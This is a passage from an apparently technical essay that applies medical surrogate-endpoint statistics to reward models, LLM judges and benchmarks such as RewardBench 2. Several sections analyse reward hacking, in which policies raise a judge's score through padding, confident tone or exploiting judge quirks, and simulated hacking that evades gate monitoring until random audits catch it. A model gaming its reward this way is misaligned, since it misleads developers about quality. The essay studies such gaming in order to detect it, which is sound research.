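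Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, addresses the step from past trials to a new one. He would use a surrogate for a definitive recommendation only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The sample size multiplier is acceptable. This is how many times more patients the new trial needs because it relies on S instead of T.
2. The prediction separation score is acceptable. This concerns how well the surrogate's predictions distinguish treatments with different effects.
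3. The new treatment works through a biological mechanism similar to that of the earlier treatments.
4. The treatments that patients receive after S has been measured are similar to those in the earlier trials.
5. There is a negligible risk of harmful side effects that appear only after S has been measured.

Investigators can calculate the first two from past trials, but the other three require clinical and biological judgment. In an earlier paper, *Surrogate Endpoint Analysis*, Baker and Kramer (2012) call the use of a surrogate an extrapolation that cannot be verified.

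By analogy, a new policy meets the third criterion if it raises the score in the same way as the policies already studied. Suppose earlier policies scored higher because they made fewer factual errors. A policy that scores higher because it sounds more confident would fail this criterion, even if its score rose by the same amount. Training against a score makes this criterion hard to guarantee, because the policy can find a way to raise the score that no earlier policy used. The fourth criterion covers changes after scoring, such as further training or a new system prompt. The fifth covers later harms, such as when a user acts on bad medical advice that read well.

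### Two constructions that separate the levels

Schultzberg treats each change to a language-model product as a trial, and his running example is a customer support agent. S is whether a language-model judge rates a reply as a correct resolution, and T is whether the customer's problem is resolved without a human taking over or the customer returning within seven days. Each change to the agent has an effect α on S and an effect β on T. The team wants a rule, which he calls a gate, for deciding from the measured effect on S whether to ship the change, drop it, or test it on users.

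He proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent, using one construction for each direction. In the first, T equals b × S plus noise within every product change, so the change affects T only through S and full capture holds. The slope b differs between changes, and four kinds of change are equally common:

| Effect on S (α) | Slope (b) | Effect on T (β = bα) |
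|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

T has a one-half chance of falling whether S rises by 1 or by 2. All of Prentice's criteria hold within each change, but the effect on S does not help predict the effect on T.

The construction depends on slopes with different signs. If b were always positive, β would always have the same sign as α, although its size could still be unpredictable. The slope could plausibly change sign for a reward score that favours length. Longer answers score higher, and they tend to be better when an assistant's answers are too short but worse when its answers are too long.

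The second construction has perfect trial-level surrogacy without full capture. For each product change,

S = αZ + noise

T = αZ + other, independent noise.

The two effects are equal, so R²_trial is 1. But within each group S does not predict T, because the two noise terms are unrelated. If α = 1 and two units have the same S, the expected value of T is 1 higher for the treated unit.

A reward model like this would order pairs of responses from the same policy no better than a coin flip, but its average score would rank policies perfectly because the noise averages out over many responses. Low held-out accuracy therefore doesn't prevent a score from being useful for comparing finished policies. The score would still be useless for training, because best-of-n selection would pick among a policy's responses according to noise, raising the score without improving quality. A reward model used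 in training needs both kinds of validity, whereas Schultzberg's gate needs only the trial-level kind.

### How noise hides a strong relationship

A team never observes the true effects α and β, only estimates from a limited number of evaluation tasks and users. In the support example, true effects on S vary across changes with a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. True effects on T have a variance of 0.09, and measurement error doubles it to 0.18. If the two errors are independent, they increase the variances but not the covariance between the effects. The observed R² is therefore

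0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

A true R²_trial of 0.6 thus appears as 0.24, the same figure as for complete response in breast cancer. Some published medical estimates may also be too low, because 44 of the 49 studies in which Belin and colleagues found an R² between treatment effects used a weighted regression, which does not correct for estimation error.

Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known measurement variances from the observed ones before computing R². In simulations with 200 product changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measures, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The corrected estimates still had a typical error of 0.17, so even 200 past changes give only a rough estimate of the relationship.

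The correction can also make a weak surrogate look strong. It assumes that the errors in the two effects are independent, which fails if a team measures S and T on the same responses. In his simulations with a true R² of 0.6, errors correlated at 0.3 raised the estimate to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. This mistake is likely with reward models, because people can easily rate the same responses that the model scored. As with the paired effects on single prompts, the remedy is to estimate the effects on score and quality from separate data, here from different sets of prompts.

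Selecting past cases causes a similar error. If a team tests on users only the changes that first did well on the evaluation, the effects on S in its records may vary so little that correcting for noise subtracts more variance than the selection left. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1. Developers who collect human ratings only for policies with promising reward scores risk the same mistake.

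### From R² to a decision

The gate ships a change when the probability that it fails to improve T is at most some limit, such as 10 percent. Schultzberg assumes that effects follow a normal distribution and calls the smallest measured gain that qualifies the surrogate threshold effect, after Burzykowski and Buyse. In the support example, the gate makes these decisions:

| True R²_trial | Gain in S needed to ship | Shipped | Dropped | Tested on users |
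|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, as high as that for disease-free survival in colon cancer, more than half of product changes still need a test on users, because most have small effects and a small gain in S can come with a loss in T.

These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship. When the team estimated it from 100 past changes and set a 5 percent limit, one simulated history in five produced a gate that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, about one in 17 did.

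The gate must also check the sign of the relationship, because R² doesn't show it. Across the five checkpoints of the invented training run used earlier to illustrate PE, the R² between the effects on score and quality is 0.81, but the correlation is −0.90, so a larger gain in score predicts lower quality. A developer who had measured only the first two checkpoints would have seen score and quality rise together.

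Five checkpoints from one run are not five independent trials, because each starts from the one before and keeps much of its behavior. Schultzberg's method assumes that past changes and the next one are independent draws from the same population. A later checkpoint breaks this assumption because further training has pushed its score beyond those seen so far. Separate training runs with different data, prompts and penalties would come closer to a set of independent trials, but would cost much more.

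### A judge that treats the two versions differently

Random noise shrinks as a team adds evaluation tasks, but bias does not. Suppose the old version of the support agent gives a good reply 63 percent of the time and the new version 65 percent, a true gain of 2 points. The judge approves 90 percent of good replies and wrongly approves 5 percent of bad ones. If it treats both versions alike, it approves

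old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

new: 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 60.25%.

The measured gain is 1.7 points, which is smaller than the true gain but has the right sign. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured effect of every product change is 0.85 times the true effect, so R²_trial is unaffected.

Now suppose the judge recognizes good replies from the new version slightly less often, 87 percent of the time, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. It approves

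new: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%.

The measured effect is −0.25 points, so a difference of 3 points in the judge's sensitivity makes a real improvement look like a loss. Adding more tasks would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. If the team knows only that the judge's error rates differ between versions by at most 3 points, a measured effect of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points. To narrow this range, people have to label replies from both versions, which the mean-residual test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* also requires.

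Training against a judge tends to create the opposite error. Suppose 65 percent of replies are still good, but the new policy has learned to write bad replies that the judge wrongly approves 8 percent of the time instead of 5. Measured quality then rises by 1.05 points with no real improvement. An ordinary product change would produce such a difference only by accident, but training on the judge's score rewards the policy for producing it.

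### The Upworthy test

Schultzberg also tried his method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly assigned readers. He started with 4,873 of the 32,487 experiments in a public archive, removed those that had too few views or came from a period when the randomization had failed, and kept one headline change from each of the remaining 183.

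S was the average of five GPT-4o-mini ratings, from 0 to 100, of how clearly the headline told readers what they would get. T was the share of readers who clicked. Noise would have lowered the measured R² by only about a third, and R²_trial was just 0.023 even after correcting for it. To ship without a user test at a risk limit of 10 percent, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on the 100-point scale, so the gate sent all 183 changes to a user test.

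The judge rated whether a headline was informative, while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by holding back the point of the story. The model was not asked to predict clicks, so the low R² is not evidence that language models predict them poorly. The test shows that the gate does not act when S and T are unrelated, even if S is measured precisely, but it cannot show how often the gate is right when it ships.

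### Why unlike interventions should not be pooled

The 183 headline changes fell into ten types, with 9 to 27 changes each. That was too few to estimate the relationship for any one type, and in such cases it is tempting to pool them. Schultzberg shows that pooling can produce strong surrogacy from nothing. Suppose there are two classes of change. In one, the effects on S and T both average −3, and in the other they both average +3. Within each class, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R²_trial is zero. In the pooled data, the difference between the classes adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance:

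R² = 9² / ((1 + 9) × (1 + 9)) = 0.81.

The team can use the pooled relationship to tell which class a change belongs to, but they already knew that. The relationship doesn't help them choose between two changes of the same class.

This problem is extreme in comparisons across language models. Suppose a reward model scores a large model higher than a small one, and people also prefer the large one. Twenty such comparisons could give an R²_trial close to 1, but the score might still fail to distinguish a good adjustment of one model from a bad one.

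Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case, in which R²_trial was 0.72 for changes resembling prompt edits, 0.02 for changes resembling a model switch, and 0.27 for the pooled data. A gate built on the pooled data, with a limit of 5 percent, shipped 9.8 percent of the model switches, and 10.6 percent of those did not improve T. A gate built for model switches alone would have sent them all to a user test.

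Buyse and colleagues argue that variety among trials in patients, study design and treatment increases confidence in a surrogate if the relationship between the effects stays the same. This is compatible with Schultzberg's warning, because no single relationship holds within every class in his pooled examples. A team can check for this by estimating each class's slope before pooling, but the check fails if the team doesn't know where the classes divide. In another of his simulations, one change in five followed a weaker relationship and was not identified as different. The estimated R² was almost exactly right, yet 26 percent of shipped changes did not improve T, when the method was supposed to limit this to 10 percent.

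For a reward model, the most important distinction is whether the policies being compared were trained against its score. Comparisons of policies that were not, like those in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, are easy to collect but cannot replace comparisons of policies that were.

### Random audits

A gate that works well at first can fail later without anyone noticing. Before adopting the gate, a team measures every change's effect on both S and T. Afterwards, it measures T only for the changes it tests on users, which in the support example are those with a measured effect on S between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. It no longer learns how changes with larger gains in S affect users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among the shipped changes, so no statistical test on those data can detect the problem.

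He simulates this with a form of reward hacking in which changes raise the evaluation score without helping users. The team considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, true gains in S beyond 2 points begin to lower T. The team still ships about 19 changes per period through the gate, and 31 percent of them fail to improve T, above the guaranteed maximum of 10 percent. Monitoring the changes that still go to user tests detects the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs.

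The remedy is to measure T for a random sample of the changes that the gate would ship. With 40 percent of shipped changes audited, a statistical alarm detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three and a half periods after it began. Harmful changes shipped after the break fell from 59 per run to 23. That audit rate is high, but the audits need not delay releases, because the team can ship each audited change to most users and withhold it from a small comparison group. With a lower rate, the alarm would still detect the problem eventually, but more harmful changes would ship first.

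The audited changes have to be a random sample of those with high scores. If the team audits only changes that look suspicious, it will miss the ones optimized to look good. To audit a reward model, the team picks at random from the policies or checkpoints that the score would approve and has people compare their responses with the starting policy's. Detecting a gain of half a point takes 512 ratings per comparison, as calculated earlier, so auditing 8 of 20 approved checkpoints would take 4,096 ratings.

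## Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

An accuracy benchmark helps a developer choose a reward model only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. Benchmark accuracy thus serves as a surrogate for policy quality, and researchers test it much as medical statisticians test a surrogate endpoint across trials. They optimize the same starting policy against each of several reward models, then compare the quality of the resulting policies with the reward models' accuracy. Each reward model supplies one data point, no matter how many prompts or votes were used to measure its policy.

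### The experiments and their correlations

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each of the ten in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they measured how much of the possible gain the stand-in delivered:

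share of gain = (T after optimizing for the stand-in − T at the start) / (T after optimizing for the truth − T at the start).

T is the average score from whichever reward model serves as the ground truth. The experiments used best-of-n selection and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured T with human votes. They had nine public reward models score the same 128,000 responses, 16 to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired every prompt's highest-scoring response with another at a randomly chosen rank, then trained a policy on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no further scores once the pairs exist. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days without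 knowing which model had written which response.

To validate RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models and PPO with 17. The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. The true endpoint, T, was the policy's average score on standard tests of mathematics, factual knowledge, coding and similar skills.

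In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a justification before giving a verdict. They used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and averaged the trained model's results on eight tests.

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | True endpoint | Correlation with accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another of the ten reward models | 0.75 (0.23 to 0.94) |
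| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another of the ten reward models | 0.64 (0.02 to 0.90) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 (0.22 to 0.95) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.89) |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.37 (−0.53 to 0.88) |

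The papers do not report these intervals. We calculated them from the number of reward models, assuming each is an independent draw. The PPO correlation for Malik and colleagues comes from their published scores, and the figure for Lai and colleagues covers one of three benchmarks.

None of these results would satisfy IQWiG, the German institute that accepts a surrogate when the lower end of the confidence interval for R is at least 0.85. The best-of-16 result comes close. The training experiments had little chance of passing, because even with an observed correlation of 0.9, a study would need about 86 reward models for the lower end to reach 0.85, and it would have to train another policy for each one.

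### How much the correlations depend on a few reward models

Wen and colleagues call their correlation weak. Their rank correlations imply that the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy about 83 percent of the time under best-of-n and 73 percent under PPO. They also checked where the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked among the nine. Under PPO, the average of one divided by its rank was 0.52. Always choosing the second-best policy would give 0.5, and choosing at random would average 0.31.

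These figures are less certain than they would be with 90 independent data points, because the 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models. Treating the combinations as independent gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.75 for the PPO correlation, which is too narrow.

The design also leaves out an important type of error, bias that all the reward models share. The ten models have the same base model and differ in which labels Wen and colleagues flipped. If all ten overrate long answers, so does the one used as ground truth, and the design doesn't count the bias as an error. Accuracy may predict less well when the reward models have consistent biases that the true endpoint does not share.

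Frick and colleagues avoid this problem because human votes are independent of the reward models. But they compared many metrics, so some could correlate well by chance. On human-preference data alone, they tested seven metrics in seven categories, and with only nine reward models, about one unrelated metric in 40 would show a correlation above 0.67. Chance is a less likely explanation for plain accuracy coming out best than it would be for most other metrics, because accuracy was already the standard measure. Using each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80, but nine data points are far too few to establish such a small difference.

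Such a correlation can depend heavily on a single reward model. In the second set of tests, a program or answer key decides which response is correct. Average accuracy on these tests has a correlation of about 0.60 with the vote-based scores, but this falls to about 0.33 without the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

Frick and colleagues also used the human-preference data, which include responses from 20 finished language models, to check whether each reward model ranked those 20 as people did. How closely a reward model matched people's ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained on its scores. This result fits the theory of surrogates, since in Schultzberg's constructions a score can rank finished policies well and still be useless for training.

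The scores that Malik and colleagues publish for PPO are the clearest case of a correlation that depends on which reward models the sample includes:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation between RewardBench 2 and the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the lowest-scoring one | 16 | 0.21 |
| All except three trained on flipped preferences | 14 | −0.72 |
| Only those matched to the policy, with labels intact | 9 | −0.26 |

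Malik and colleagues included the three flipped models as deliberately poor examples. The worst scored 6 on RewardBench 2, well below the roughly 25 expected from guessing, so it had learned to score bad answers above good ones. PPO against it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. This one model accounts for most of the correlation across all 17 models.

The nine matched reward models scored from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark, while their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The two lowest-scoring reward models produced policies at 60.7 and 60.2, among the best. The interval for the correlation between benchmark and policy scores runs from −0.79 to 0.49, but the policy scores varied too little to give any benchmark much to predict. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy at its best checkpoint across several training settings, which hides any later decline.

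### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The reversal in the third row of the table comes from the remaining five reward models, which were mismatched with the policy. Three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model. The other two came from the same Tulu model as the policy, but their preference data had a different mix of prompts from those used in PPO.

The highest-scoring Llama-based model reached about 73 on RewardBench 2, above every matched model. In best-of-16 selection, the three Llama-based models gave the top three results of the 17. PPO training with these models raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. A developer who chose by benchmark rank would therefore have gained almost nothing from training, while a reward model that scored more than 20 points lower on the benchmark produced a six-point gain. Malik and colleagues repeated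 these runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. The pattern also appears with four other sets of benchmark scores, including the original RewardBench and Frick and colleagues' tests.

The cause is unclear. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model, so the two families are closely related. Shared ancestry also does not help in every set-up. When Frick and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the unrelated InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best policy, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B produced a policy that people liked no more than the starting one. Their DPO training used only responses from the starting policy. PPO generates new responses as the policy changes, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit weaknesses specific to the reward model.

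This difference probably also explains why accuracy predicts best-of-n better in both studies that tried the two methods. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the starting policy already produces, much as a benchmark does. However, the correlation of 0.87 in Malik and colleagues' work applies where candidate responses vary a lot in quality. They generated responses with the weaker Tulu model because, when they tried stronger models, a higher proportion of the 16 candidates were correct, which left the reward models less to choose between.

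### Two judges with equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that benchmarks could not separate:

| Measure | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human preferences | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct verdicts with an unsound reason, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |

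The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but only the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on the tests. The policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed, and a developer who watched only the reward and the benchmark scores would have had no warning.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call spurious correctness, where a judge picks the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset after a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. Training against such a judge could teach a policy to write lists. To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference justification for each pair and decide whether the judge's reasons matched it. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right.

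Across the judges studied by Lai and colleagues, fidelity correlated with the trained policy's average at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. Accuracy is a better predictor among the six judges for which they tabulate policy results, a group that excludes RRM-32B. Its correlation in that group is 0.81 on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.90 for fidelity, and about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks. Most of accuracy's weakness as a predictor therefore appears to come from the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B.

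That is still a serious failure, because developers use benchmarks largely to avoid such a collapse. But it is one case, and the fidelity score needs a test on judges that its inventors did not build. Two of the six judges were trained to match reference justifications, and one of those two produced the best policy. The other comparisons are mixed. Ordinary training on verdicts raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 but lowered its fidelity, and the policy trained with it improved slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. The same training raised the smaller judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 percent, but its policy got slightly worse, from 58.1 to 57.6.

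The average over eight tests also hides opposite effects on individual tests. Training against the smaller of these judges raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation, from 26.5 to 53.1, but lowered its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 67.6 to 58.3. Whether the trained policy is better than the original depends on how much weight a developer gives each test.

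### A reversed ranking in creative writing

The strongest contrary result from 2026 is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Its comparison of successive versions of one judge already suggested that accuracy can mislead. The main experiment compares two types of judge at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Thinking" judges reason before choosing between two stories, and "Answer-Only" judges give only a verdict. The Thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. The researchers then trained policies by online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly labels new pairs of stories from the current policy.

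In seven of eight matched settings, the Answer-Only judge produced the policy with the higher peak quality. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the peaks were 961 and 803 on the paper's Elo scale. If accuracy had no effect on the outcome, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. The eight settings also share some models, so the evidence for a general reversal is weaker than it would be from eight independent settings. The results are stronger evidence against using accuracy to choose between the two types of judge.

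The measure of quality is also open to doubt. Policies were scored by a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs, and answers without reasoning. The Answer-Only judges were trained the same way, so they may share some of this evaluator's quirks, and a policy that scores well with one would then score well with the other. The paper cautions that the ranking depends on this evaluator, and a limited check with a different one was inconclusive. The two types of judge also differ in how they were trained, so the reversal cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

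Large differences in judge accuracy did predict which policy performed better. Training the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge raised its accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 percent and also raised the policy's peak score. With Answer-Only judges of the same size, the policy trained with the trained judge scored higher throughout the run, peaking at 961, compared with 476 for the untrained judge's policy.

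### Why equal accuracy can give unequal policies

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but training does not. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses which responses gain probability under policy gradient methods, the class that includes PPO. In the simplest version of its model, each response has its own adjustable parameter, called a logit, that controls how likely it is. The logit of response y changes at the rate

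π(y) × (r(y) − average r),

where π(y) is the response's current probability. A common response with a slightly better score than average can therefore grow faster than a rare response with a much better one.

Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 50 percent and a poor one 49 percent, with true rewards of 1, 0.3 and 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the logits of the excellent and mediocre answers grow at rates of 0.0084 and 0.07. Training at first favours the mediocre answer, and the paper proves that a policy can stall near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, it is less accurate because it no longer ranks mediocre above poor, but only the excellent answer's logit grows.

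Other errors have almost no effect, such as a wrong score for a response that stays below average or that the policy hardly ever produces during the training period. So the same error can help, harm or do nothing, depending on the starting policy. The paper also tests versions of accuracy that weight errors by their expected harm. These usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

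Experiments by Wen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They built test sets from responses of different quality and checked which set's accuracy best predicted the outcome. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and one of the best responses with a middling one for PPO, presumably because PPO moves the policy further up the quality range.

The choice of prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain on mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, even the matching category had a correlation of only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on others. The correlation with PPO results weakened steadily as GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts. *Personalized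 RewardBench*, which uses test criteria tailored to each user, reports a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve.

Taking test responses from the model to be optimized later did not consistently improve predictions. Calibration error, which compares the confidence implied by a reward model's scores with how often they are right, was nearly useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. Gehrmann criticizes RewardBench 2 for not measuring calibration, but that omission may therefore matter less for choosing a reward model than for interpreting its scores.

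Even on the best test set, accuracy does not determine how a policy responds to stronger selection. If a reward score were true quality plus independent normal noise, an accuracy of 75 percent would mean that half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, however strong the selection. Wen and colleagues found reward models that did not fit this relationship. When they treated the unflipped reward model as the truth, quality hardly fell as n increased, but when they treated another model as the truth, quality fell for nearly all the stand-ins, including some of similar accuracy.

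### What a correlation across reward models can establish

All these experiments replace one reward model with another and measure whether the policy gets better or worse. They do not test whether quality improves when the score from any one reward model rises. A benchmark could rank reward models perfectly even if training on any of them made the policy worse.

Frick and colleagues' results show why trained policies should be compared with the starting policy, which had an Arena score of 1178. Five reward models produced policies that scored higher, up to 1216, but the other four produced policies that scored between 1172 and 1176. These four shortfalls are within the margin of error, so the training probably produced no improvement that voters noticed. One of the four reward models had 340 billion parameters. The 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies is also modest, since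 on the usual scale it means that people prefer the better policy's response about 56 percent of the time.

A correlation is also specific to the training method, starting policy, prompts and penalty that produced it, much as the evidence for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate is largely specific to statins. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, changing the family of the reward model reversed the relationship. In the creative-writing experiments, the order of two judges reversed between the peak and the end of training. A benchmark validated with DPO on fixed pairs may therefore fail for a long PPO run, a limitation that Frick and colleagues note in their own results.

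The evidence is also limited because only Frick and colleagues measured the true endpoint, T, with human votes. The other studies relied on another model or on test scores. No published correlation covered here combines human judgments of T with reinforcement learning against a changing policy, which is when a developer most needs the benchmark to work.

### Benchmarks as a screen for bad reward models

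Defenders of benchmarks can accept all this and still argue that a small test is worth running if it removes the worst candidates. RewardBench 2 requires a reward model to score fewer than 10,000 responses. For each reward model, Frick and colleagues had to score 128,000 responses, train a policy, and collect about 2,000 comparisons involving that policy.

The data support this defence when a reward model has gross faults. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, any RewardBench 2 cut-off between 42 and 49 would have rejected all three reward models trained on flipped preferences and kept all nine good ones. A cut-off is easy to choose after seeing the results, but these faults were large. Using the worst reward model would have lowered policy quality by 16 points, and its benchmark score made the problem obvious in advance.

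Whether this kind of screen catches a faulty model depends on the test set. One of the three faulty models matched 62.2 percent of the human preferences in Frick and colleagues' data, well within the nine good models' range of 59.5 to 63.5 percent. But it scored only about 42 on RewardBench 2, and its policy finished more than three points below the good models' policies. Human-preference accuracy was the best predictor in Frick and colleagues' experiment, yet screening on it would have missed this model.

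The evidence that benchmark accuracy helps in choosing among reward models that pass a cut-off is much weaker. Frick and colleagues selected their nine reward models partly for high scores on the original RewardBench, and among those nine, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. The selection narrowed the range of scores, which makes a weak or reversed correlation more likely, but developers face a similarly narrow range when they choose from the top of a leaderboard. RRM-32B and all five of the mismatched reward models would have passed any reasonable cut-off.

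Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use PPO apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the top-scoring model. This would avoid the mismatches in their experiments. The advice would not have helped a developer choose between Lai and colleagues' two judges, whose benchmark accuracy was almost equal.

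## How a higher score can go with a worse outcome

When Lai and colleagues trained a policy against the judge RRM-32B, the reward kept rising while the policy collapsed. Medical statisticians call the equivalent result in a trial a surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term for cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. Chen and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the treatment can affect the true endpoint only through the surrogate, which is the strictest of the usual criteria.

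*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes the paradox using a strong positive correlation between the surrogate S and the true outcome T, rather than an effect of S on T. This version suits reward models better, because a high score does not make a response good. In both versions, whether the paradox occurs depends on what is being compared. For example, a late checkpoint can score higher than an earlier one and be worse, but still be better than the policy that training started from.

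### Three routes to the paradox

VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise. The treatment may harm T directly, without going through S. S and T may be correlated only because something else causes both. Or the people whose S the treatment changes may not be the people whose T depends on S. MacCormick and colleagues set these out as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate.

A treatment can improve the surrogate and also harm the patient directly, as the arrhythmia drugs must have done. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of chemotherapy. Doctors may judge it by whether the cancer has progressed after six months, but the drugs can also shorten a patient's life by damaging the heart or kidneys. Similarly, training might make a policy's answers more detailed but also teach it to invent sources, which the reward model cannot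 check. If the extra detail raises quality by 0.5 and the invented sources lower it by 0.8, the score rises while quality falls by 0.3.

A common cause can produce a strong correlation between S and T even if changing S does nothing for T. Suppose fit people have more of a protein in their blood and also live longer. A drug that adds the protein would not lengthen anyone's life, and it would shorten lives if the protein were slightly harmful. *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes the paradox to unobserved common causes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a reward-model version. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A policy trained against it then writes longer answers that contain no more information,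 and quality falls if readers mind the extra length.

The paradox can also arise when the patients or prompts whose scores rise are not the ones for which a higher score goes with a better outcome. Suppose 40 percent of prompts are complex questions, where each extra point of score goes with a gain of 1 point in quality. The other 60 percent are simple questions, where it goes with a loss of 0.2 points because the reward model favours long answers. Averaged over all prompts, each extra point of score goes with a gain of 0.28 points in quality. But if training raises the score by 2 points on the simple questions and does not change it on the complex ones, the average score rises by 1.2 points and average quality falls by 0.24.

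A treatment can harm many people even when its average effect on T is positive. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's S, a higher S never worsens anyone's T, and Prentice's full-capture criterion holds. The treatment raises T by 0.03 on average but harms 23.5 percent of individuals. A trial can usually only bound that percentage, but a developer could use the paired ratings described earlier to estimate the share of prompts on which quality fell.

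MacCormick and colleagues say that an investigator can trust a surrogate more if the answer to all three questions is "probably not", though they call this a subjective judgement. For a reward model, the answer to the common-cause question is always yes, since the content of a response determines both its score and its quality. Trust in the score therefore depends on whether training changes the content in ways that affect the score and true quality alike.

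### An example with padding

Suppose responses to a prompt differ in two respects: D, the amount of useful detail, and P, the amount of padding, such as repeated points and stock phrases. Readers value detail and mildly dislike padding, but the reward model gives both the same credit:

T = D − 0.2P

S = D + P.

In the responses a developer has logged from the starting policy, D and P are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.1. The correlation between score and quality is then

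corr(S, T) = (1 − 0.2 × 0.1) / √(1.1 × 1.004) ≈ 0.93,

which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 88 percent. Few reward models do as well on hard benchmarks.

Suppose training adds 3 units of padding to every response and leaves the detail unchanged. The average score rises by 3, and average quality falls by 0.6. As with the flattery example, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses from the new policy stays the same, at 88 percent. On pairs with one response from each policy, the new policy's response scores higher 98 percent of the time but is better only 34 percent of the time. The reward model orders only 36 percent of these pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

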